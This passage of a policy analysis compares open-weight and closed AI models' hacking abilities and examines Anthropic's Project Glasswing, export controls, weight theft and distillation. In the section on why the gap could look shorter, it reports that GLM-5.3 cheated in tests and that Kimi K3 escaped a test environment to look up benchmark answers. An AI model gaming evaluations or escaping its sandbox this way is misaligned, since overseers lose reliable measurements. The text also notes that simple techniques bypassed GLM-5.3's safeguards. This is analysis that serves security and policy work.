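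According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI rewarded GLM-5.3 during training for finding security flaws, then delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. By September the weights were public, and Anthropic's researchers had tested the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders. Both models could build complete exploits on their own. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models.

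Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this comparison, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If Fasano and colleagues are right, the large gap in exploit writing seen with Kimi K3 in July had mostly closed a month or two later, four to five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI's latest measurement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the detailed results.

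| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: 23 steps, attacker starts inside a network with antivirus software on every machine | Finished 3 of 10 runs, average step 20 | Finished 2 of 10 runs, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced: attacker starts outside, without a password | Finished 1 of 10 runs | Finished none, best run reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: no planted way in | Finished none of 12 runs | Finished none of 12 runs |

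Each successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards for the tests, but it used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and Kimi refused no requests.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, about four and a half months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's hosted release and almost five months before the publication of its weights. AISI concluded that this gap had broadly held since July, but it had too few runs to rule out modest differences between the models. The networks also had nobody defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, though this applied to both models.

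The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well as Mythos 5 on the new ranges, the open-weight model was about six months behind.

### What Moonshot removed

Kimi K3.1 Pro performed this well even though Moonshot had tried to make it worse at hacking. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model got better at exploiting flaws as its later training expanded, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general coding material.

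Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version that Moonshot trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

The filtering therefore undid 9.5 points of a 57.2-point improvement, or about a sixth. Moonshot had made the full improvement in the 99 days between the two releases, so at an even pace 9.5 points would take about 16 days. This crude conversion suggests that the filtering held the model back by weeks.

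It probably delayed attackers even less. Anyone who wanted a better open-weight model for writing exploits could use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which Constantin reports scored 85.7% by Moonshot's own count. Anyone with Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights can also train it on hacking data again. The experiment is still useful because few developers have published a comparison of the same model with and without such data.

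Moonshot said it aimed to avoid open-weight releases that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed this principle, the gap could not fall to zero. But the principle is voluntary, and Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to be good at finding flaws.

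### General ability and task length

Open-weight models are about as far behind closed ones in other skills as in hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed models on that index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about 8 points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The same gap in points can therefore correspond to quite different gaps in months, depending on which models one compares.

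The doubling time for the length of hacking tasks shows how much ability a gap in months represents. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* recounts that AISI's estimate fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures AI progress, had independently found a doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering tasks. At AISI's later rate:

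- 4 months behind: 2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8
- 7 months behind: 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

The best closed models could thus handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model. If closed models improved faster, with task length doubling every three months, a five-month gap would mean they could handle tasks more than three times as long. The difference in ability could therefore grow even if the gap in months stayed the same or shrank.

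### What the gap means for export controls

No government required developers to keep these weights secret. The American rule on weights never took effect, and the order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Developers kept the weights private because they earn money from hosted access and can monitor its use. Chip shortages may have contributed to the gap, but controls on the models themselves contributed almost nothing.

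The gap is therefore roughly the most that controls on closed models alone can add. If a government banned foreigners from using a new closed model and nobody evaded the ban, a foreign buyer would have to wait for the open-weight equivalent:

added delay ≤ gap ≈ 4 to 7 months

A lasting ban would make the buyer wait this long again for each new closed model. The buyer would stay several months behind for as long as the ban held, but the ban would not widen the gap.

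A ban would delay most actors by less than the maximum. A Chinese company that Anthropic already refuses to serve gains nothing from hosted access unless it can get around the refusal, so a ban would delay it only by the time between its earliest workaround and the open-weight release. A state that can build or steal a model within three months would be delayed by three months at most.

Export controls may delay criminals hardly at all, even if nobody evades them. AISI and CAISI switch off closed models' safeguards before comparing them with open-weight models. Criminals have to use the public versions, which refuse many of their requests. If they can't get past the refusals, an open-weight model may already be the best hacking tool available to them, even if a closed model does better in tests with its safeguards off.

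The cap assumes that developers keep publishing strong models and that the ban doesn't slow them down. If China stopped open releases, a ban on closed models could add much more delay. It could also add somewhat more if open-weight developers rely on distilling closed models, because equivalent open models would then arrive later.

### Why the gap could be shorter than it looks

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. An attacker might make that effort, or retrain the model.

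AISI's token limit also hides a difference in price. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, an independent test in which models tried to break into websites and other systems, reports that a full round cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Claude Opus 4.7. For the price of one round with the closed model, an attacker could run the open-weight model 36 times. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, at least one of 36 would succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁶). This assumes the attempts are independent, and in a defended network the failed ones might alert someone.

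### Why the gap could be longer than it looks

Some benchmarks have become too easy to separate the best models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's short-task suite, even with the limit on tokens. Once an open-weight model also scores close to 100%, it will look equal to them even if they can do much harder tasks. This problem did not affect the July result, because GLM-5.2 matched models from before the suite became too easy. It would affect a new measurement with the same tasks, but harder ranges such as Doing Life avoid it for now.

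Cheating can also make an open-weight model look better than it is. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in Irregular's tests. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Closed models sometimes cheat too, so it is unclear how much cheating changes the comparison.

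The estimates also leave out abilities that open-weight models have not yet matched, because testers can measure the full lag only once an open-weight model catches up. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 of its runs, so the gap is still open for intrusions into well-secured networks. AISI expects open-weight models to reach the present closed frontier during 2027, according to Faisal, which could mean a wait of a few months or more than a year.

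A sudden jump at the frontier could lengthen the gap if open-weight developers found it unusually hard to reproduce. AISI warned of this uncertainty in July, after the large April jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro then reached similar levels after roughly the usual delay. That is some evidence against a longer gap, but only from a single jump.

The lag is measured from when a developer releases or announces a closed model, which may be some time after the developer first had it. Before release, outsiders can get the model only by stealing its weights, so controls on sales and hosted access don't affect how soon they get it. If a developer finishes a model three months before release, a thief who takes it immediately will have it seven to ten months before an open-weight equivalent appears. Protecting unreleased weights can therefore add more delay than sales controls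 can, at least against the few states capable of stealing them.

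## Project Glasswing and the worth of a head start to defenders

Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in four to seven months, and that delay makes software safer only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders that time by offering its strongest hacking model only to selected organisations. The results of this programme, Project Glasswing, are the best public evidence of how much a head start of a few months helps defenders.

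### Who got the model, and when

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

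The model had already found flaws that people and automated tools had missed. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Access then widened in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined on 2 June, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards meant to block hacking. On 21 August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested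 repairs but cannot give the model other instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit.

In October Anthropic sorted vetted security teams into three tiers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives test results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for an unvetted user, 46 in the tier for defensive work, and none in the tier for authorised penetration testing, where the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. Glasswing members moved to the third tier, which has the fewest safeguards. Anthropic is in effect running a private licensing system, examining the customer and the stated use much as export officials do.

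The open-weight model GLM-5.3 was writing exploits at a similar level by September. The first partners therefore had a head start of about five months over anyone who had to wait for an open-weight model. Anthropic created this head start voluntarily, without any export control.

Other developers have run comparable programmes. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, which relaxes its models' refusals for security professionals who verify their identity. It kept selling the underlying models to everyone, so vetted users mainly gained fewer refusals rather than an earlier start. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that writes fixes for security flaws, and said it had already contributed 72 to open-source projects. Z.AI's delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights was too short to give defenders much of a head start.

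### What the partners found in their own software

Anthropic reported in its update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

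By October the total was much larger. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from the partners' work between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software up to October. Anthropic rated more than 33,000 of these as serious. The figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

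These are counts of flaws found, and nobody has published how many of the 129,000 the partners repaired. Outsiders can't check, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco often fix their own products without saying who or what found the problem. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the public record covers only the open-source part of the programme. There are some indirect signs of repair. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Epoch AI recorded a 2026 spike in severe flaws published by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Cisco.

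### What happened in open-source software

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software on a dashboard. The largest number is the count of candidates, which *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. The security project Openwall (2026) preserved the first published count of reports and fixes, and Garrity (2026) recorded the September figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

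| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Fixed by maintainers | Share of reported flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,300 | 421 | about 18% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

(The September figure for reports is an estimate. It adds the flaws that Anthropic's public ledger listed as reported to those it listed as fixed, a method that gives almost exactly the official total for November.)

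Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, fixed about three flaws a day between May and September and just under four a day after that. Over the same periods, reports of flaws rose from between six and seven a day to about 50, so the share fixed fell in the autumn.

The number of fixes is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the most detailed criticism of the programme, counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. The 217 comes from the ledger, where Anthropic lists each flaw and its status. The dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Cornelißen, who compared the two counts, concludes that VulnCheck's individual figures are correct but that the lower count makes the repair rate look worse than it is. The ledger had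 received only two bulk updates by September, so it is probably out of date. Both companies have a commercial interest in the issue, since VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model.

VulnCheck's doubts about quality are better founded. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed candidates were real, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates, about 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

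Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program that comes with most computers, has described the work this makes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that he received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were still undecided. Results from one project can't be generalised to all 680, and curl may have fewer serious flaws left to find because its code has had unusually close attention for years.

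### From a flaw to a safe system

A flaw stops being useful to attackers only after several people have each done their part:

1. **Verification.** Someone reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is. Anthropic uses six outside security firms for this and calls it the step that limits the pace.
2. **Report.** The finder tells the maintainers privately. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet managed to report.
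3. **Fix.** Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. This average can include only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, 75 of 530 at the time, so the usual wait was longer.
4. **Release.** The maintainers publish a corrected version. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to allow 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027.
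5. **Installation.** Everyone who runs the software has to update it.

Installing fixes is often the slowest step. The best data concern the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations have more reason to hurry with these flaws than with any others. But a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, reported by CyberScoop, found that they fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days.

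Part of the cause is the growing number of flaws. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, notes that the median organisation in Verizon's study had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied over a billion patching records for the study, compares defenders to people on a treadmill that keeps getting faster.

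Attackers can be much quicker than defenders. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). In the same research, attackers began to exploit high-severity flaws within three days on average, and AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked (Townsend, 2026). Most attackers are therefore already faster than most defenders without help from a model like Mythos.

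*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) gives a very different figure, a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue. About 13% of the flaws were in the catalogue by the day of publication, and 47% took more than a year. Heaton's method probably exaggerates the delay, since CISA may confirm an attack long after it happened, and it started the catalogue only in 2021, so older flaws could not show a short delay. But his data show that attackers profit from flaws that are years old, which they can do only because many machines still run the faulty version.

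Some of those machines will never get an update. Manufacturers stop supporting old routers, cameras and medical devices, and the operator of a power station may be unable to stop a controller long enough to update it. There seems to be no reliable count of such equipment. Operators have to protect it in other ways, such as disconnecting it from the internet and monitoring the network around it. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an October programme in which Anthropic brought in 11 firms to use Claude to defend industrial equipment.

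### A simple model of exposure

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders install fixes. Suppose that a share *u* of the affected systems never gets fixed, and that owners fix half of the remaining systems every *h* months. After a head start of *D* months:

share still exposed = u + (1 − u) × 2^(−D/h)

The table uses u = 0.2, meaning that a fifth of systems never get the fix.

| Head start (D) | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
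|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 70% | 91% |
| 5 months | 45% | 80% |
| 7 months | 36% | 73% |
| 12 months | 25% | 60% |

These numbers are illustrative. Moody's median of 87 days is close to the three-month case, but the 20% is an assumption, and no head start can reduce exposure below it.

The second part of the formula depends only on the ratio of D to h, so fixing systems four times as fast does as much good as a head start four times as long. Owners who take 12 months to fix half of their systems would need 20 months to reach the 45% that quicker owners reach in five. With a five-month head start, one more month of delay lowers exposure by about five percentage points for the quick owners and three for the slow ones. An export control that added a month would therefore help, but less than a modest improvement in patching would.

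Owners also have less time to install a fix than the formula assumes, because they can't start until the fix exists. If finding, checking, reporting and fixing a flaw take three of the five months, only two remain for installation, and exposure is 70% or 91%. Most open-source flaws in Anthropic's count still had no fix by November. Even if all 629 fixes had been available for a full five months, and owners had installed them at the faster rate, average exposure across the 5,087 reported flaws would have been 1 − 0.12 × (1 − 0.45), or about 93%. This average counts all flaws equally, though maintainers presumably fixed the worst first.

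Firefox is at the opposite extreme. Mozilla owns the code, and most copies update themselves. If half of the remaining fixable copies update every two weeks and 2% of all copies never do, about 2% are still exposed after five months, so a five-month head start is ample. The value of a few months depends heavily on whether one organisation can both fix the software and deliver the fix.

### The case for a few months

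Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the general argument in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. When a leading developer first reaches a dangerous capability, few others can match it. The cost of matching it then falls quickly, so the capability spreads, and governments would need ever more intrusive controls to stop it. Toner calls the time before it spreads an adaptation buffer and argues that governments and companies should use this time to prepare society, because they can't expect to contain the capability indefinitely.

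Anthropic has described Glasswing as a "window of time" for defenders to find and fix flaws. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. A small group can also protect many people. For most of the organisations that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Defenders also need not fix every flaw. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft analysis, finds that real attacks concentrate on a small subset. Defenders who can identify that subset could achieve a lot in five months.

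The buffer may be shorter than planners expect. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. About three months later, at least one open-weight model had reached a similar level of exploit writing. It is also hard to predict when a buffer will end, and each stronger model starts a new one while defenders are still working through the flaws the last model found.

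### The case that the delay is wasted

Critics reply that defenders already had more reports than they could handle. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. TNW (2026) reported that patching could not keep pace. The experts Todd consulted in October for *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also thought that repair was the real bottleneck.

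Anthropic largely agrees with this. It wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source repairs. In October it released a scanner that sends unchecked findings directly to projects that ask for them, which moves verification from Anthropic's contractors to the maintainers. Nearly 5,000 unchecked reports had already gone out by then. Cornelißen writes that Curl has since decided to accept reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what the project calls an "avalanche" of reports.

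Public models can also find many of the flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its code scanner for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in the whole Glasswing count by November. The businesses had paid staff to repair their own code and did not have to persuade anyone else to fix it. Money for maintainers might therefore do more for open-source security than earlier access to a better model. Holding back Mythos Preview may still have protected systems that nobody had yet repaired, because public models were much weaker at turning flaws into working exploits.

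### Whether delay helps attackers who already have access

A restricted release protects people only against attackers who lack the capability. If a state steals the weights in the first month, or someone at one of about 200 partner organisations misuses their access, everyone else has to defend themselves with weaker tools.

The queue of unreported flaws creates a similar risk, because someone else may find the same flaw while Anthropic's report waits. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them. One example in VulnCheck's June review was a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. The security company AISLE had found it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. The duplicates show that independent discovery is common, but they don't show how often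 criminals find the same flaws, because these finders reported theirs and an attacker would keep quiet.

Publishing flaws carries a risk too. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a program for running websites. The other was in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing server. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reports that this flaw let an attacker bypass the login and run programs on the machine.

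VulnCheck takes the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Two in 442 is about 0.5%, while Heaton's analysis found 1,656 exploited flaws in 248,176 public records, or about 0.7%, so the flaws that Claude found look roughly as attractive to attackers as any others. They have also been public for less time, so the share exploited may still catch up. The low figure would be equally expected if maintainers had repaired the worst flaws before publication, which was the purpose of the head start.

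### Defenders left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, but about 200 had them. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which is easier for a bank than for a volunteer who maintains a program. A small hospital benefits indirectly when its suppliers fix their products, but it can't use the model to check its own network or software that only it runs.

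Other defenders lack access because of their nationality. The first partners were mostly American, and the June order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 then cut off defenders in every country for 18 days. Chinese hospitals and power companies, which Anthropic does not serve, depend on repairs that other people make. They can get repairs to open-source software, since anyone may download the corrected version, but repairs to a company's private code protect only its customers.

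The release of a strong open-weight model ends the wait for these defenders, as it does for criminals. Since September, any security team with enough computing power has been able to run GLM-5.3 on its own code. A control that delayed the next such model by five months would keep it from attackers for five months, but also from every defender outside a programme like Glasswing.

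## How far the earlier cases carry over to model weights

A delay would also hold up defenders, so whether it is worth having depends partly on how long it would last. The earlier controls give some guidance on its length. Model weights differ from each of the goods those controls covered but share some features with all of them.

### The cases side by side

Seven conditions account for most of the differences in added delay between the cases. One is tacit skill, which people learn by doing and can't fully write down.

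| | Computers for the Soviet bloc | Encryption | Intrusion software | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | High for machines, almost nothing for software | Almost nothing | Low, but buyers need the vendor's support | Very high | Almost nothing |
| Tacit skill | A lot to manufacture | Little | Some | A great deal to manufacture, some to use | A great deal to train a model, little to run one |
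| Suppliers | Few for supercomputers, many for small machines | Hundreds of products by 1999 | About 43 makers | Very few | A few American developers, and several Chinese ones that publish weights |
| Agreement among supplier states | Good, with exceptions | Weak | Common list, uneven licensing | Partial | None |
| Buyer's absorption | Poor | Good | Vendors did much of the work | Good in China | Good in China, and others need little |
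| Speed of progress | Fast | Moderate | Moderate | Fast | Very fast |
| Cost to defenders | Small | Large | Small after 2017 | Probably small | Large if the control is broad |
| Added delay | 1 to 3 years | None for experts, 2 to 5 years for ordinary users | 0 to 1 year | 1 to 2 months, probably more | 18 days at most, from the June 2026 order |

Most of the delays in the last row are inferences, and the one for weights comes from a single short order.

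According to Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, controls on digital goods such as software and data have been far less effective than controls on physical ones. The table mostly supports this. Controls lasted longest when the product was hard to manufacture and buyers had few other suppliers. AI chips still fit that description. American Action Forum reports that Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips supplied 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025.

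Encryption is the exception, because ordinary users took whatever their browser came with and waited as long for stronger encryption as Soviet factories did for some machinery. They did not look for anything better. A criminal who wants a hacking model will look for one, but a hospital that wants to scan its own network is much more like the browser user.

Delays are hard to compare when the technologies improve at such different speeds. One way to compare them is to count how many times performance doubled during each delay. Computers of a given price doubled in speed about every 18 months, while AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months.

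- CoCom, 1 to 3 years: 12/18 to 36/18 ≈ 0.7 to 2 doublings
- Closed models, 4 to 7 months: 4/4.7 to 7/4.7 ≈ 0.9 to 1.5 doublings

A perfectly effective ban on closed models, which no ban has been, would set a follower back about as far, in technical terms, as CoCom set back Soviet computing. The comparison is loose because a doubling in speed is not equivalent to a doubling in task length.

### Where weights fit

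Model weights, like advanced chips, are hard to produce, because training requires enormous computing power and rare expertise. But copying finished weights costs almost nothing. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 3 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in under seven hours.

Running a model is harder than copying it because the whole model has to fit in the chips' memory. An Nvidia B300 holds 288 gigabytes, so a 3-terabyte model needs at least 11 of them. Few criminals own that many, but they can rent them or pay a company that already runs the model.

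Model weights differ most from what the Soviet Union bought in how little skill they take to use. The Yerevan memory plant ran at a fraction of its capacity because its new owners lacked good materials and experience. A model that can plan and carry out an intrusion supplies most of the technical skill. Its users must still choose targets, avoid arrest and make use of whatever they take, so an inexperienced gang would probably gain less from the same weights than an intelligence service would.

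Having a model's weights is not enough to know how to train the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* calls that knowledge algorithmic insight and notes that it is spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads. A thief can't take all of it in one file, though a short conversation may reveal an important part. A state that steals only weights is therefore somewhat like the Soviet engineers who copied IBM, starting each time from a machine the leader has already finished. It has one advantage over them, since a stolen model can help write the code for its successor.

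### Theft

A licence requirement does not stop a thief, so any delay to theft comes from the developer's security. The standard analysis is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They sort attackers into five groups by skill and resources and define five security levels, each meant to stop one more group. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary of the same title.

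| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who try many targets |
| SL3 | Organised crime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services |
| SL5 | The same services when the weights are a top priority |

Developers don't publish which level they meet, so the speaker offered only a personal estimate in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights that the research group FAR.AI put online. The speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on their researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming rarer.

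Very probably, no developer has reached SL5, because the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is only a first version of the requirements, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force still building prototypes to make SL5 something companies could adopt. A state with one of the best intelligence services can therefore probably steal weights if it wants them badly enough. A smaller state may manage it against a careless developer, while most criminal groups would fail against a developer at SL3. There seems to be no published estimate of how many months a theft would take. This is a serious gap because theft may be a rival state's fastest route to these capabilities.

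### Distillation

Distillation needs no access to the weights, so none of these levels protects against it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how a developer can use a stronger model's answers. The developer can have that model generate practice problems with solutions, collect its step-by-step reasoning, or use it to remove errors from training data or grade the model in training. The developer can target particular skills by choosing the questions.

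In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made between 22 April and 5 June, to operators linked to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, an American policy group. SCSP describes the figures as minimums and as allegations that nobody outside Anthropic has verified. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

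Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS overstates each company's share of these when it concludes that it would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model. An equal third would be 8 to 21 times as large, and the shares were far from equal. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or under 1%. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's 6.4 billion.

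Lambert thinks that distillation can help a developer catch up much faster, but that the campaigns Anthropic described had a very mixed effect (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects). He adds that nobody knows how much use went undetected.

Nobody has measured how many months distillation saves. CNAS explains that this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the companies have. The overall gap between American and Chinese models is little help. On SCSP's reading of an Epoch AI index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. SCSP accepts that this pattern can't show how much was due to distillation and how much to good Chinese engineering.

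Distillation probably saves Chinese developers up to three months, though this is a weak inference. Parekh's estimate that the American lead could grow to about nine months implies that losing smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation together would delay Chinese developers by three to six months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit for the lead. Losing the chips alone might account for about three and a half months of delay over a year, which leaves up to two and a half months for distillation. Z.AI's delay with GLM-5.5, which a source partly blamed on blocked distillation, is consistent with this.

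Distillation may matter less for hacking than for general ability. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disagreed that this was still consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. Z.AI is not among the four companies that Anthropic accused in the disclosures SCSP covers. It also got GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws at least partly by training for it directly. Even so, Z.AI's delays suggest that it distilled somebody's model.

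Closing this route takes time. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. It proposes putting the companies on the Entity List, then restricting their access to American cloud computing, and finally cutting them off from the American financial system. Any of these steps would make distilling harder, but the article also describes how Chinese companies got around each earlier restriction on chips. And once a Chinese developer has published a model with distilled abilities, others can distil from that model without using an American service.

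Epoch AI points out that copying a rival's methods or training on its outputs (distillation) mainly helps a developer catch up, not overtake. Distillation can therefore shorten a lag but is unlikely to end it. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) warns about current estimates of the lag, separating what Chinese developers can do alone from what they take from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If American developers slowed down, the borrowed part would stop growing, and the lag would depend on what Chinese developers could do alone.

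### Hosted access

Foreign customers of a hosted model get access to a capability but do not possess the technology, as Tech Policy Press describes it. The developer can therefore refuse requests and close accounts.

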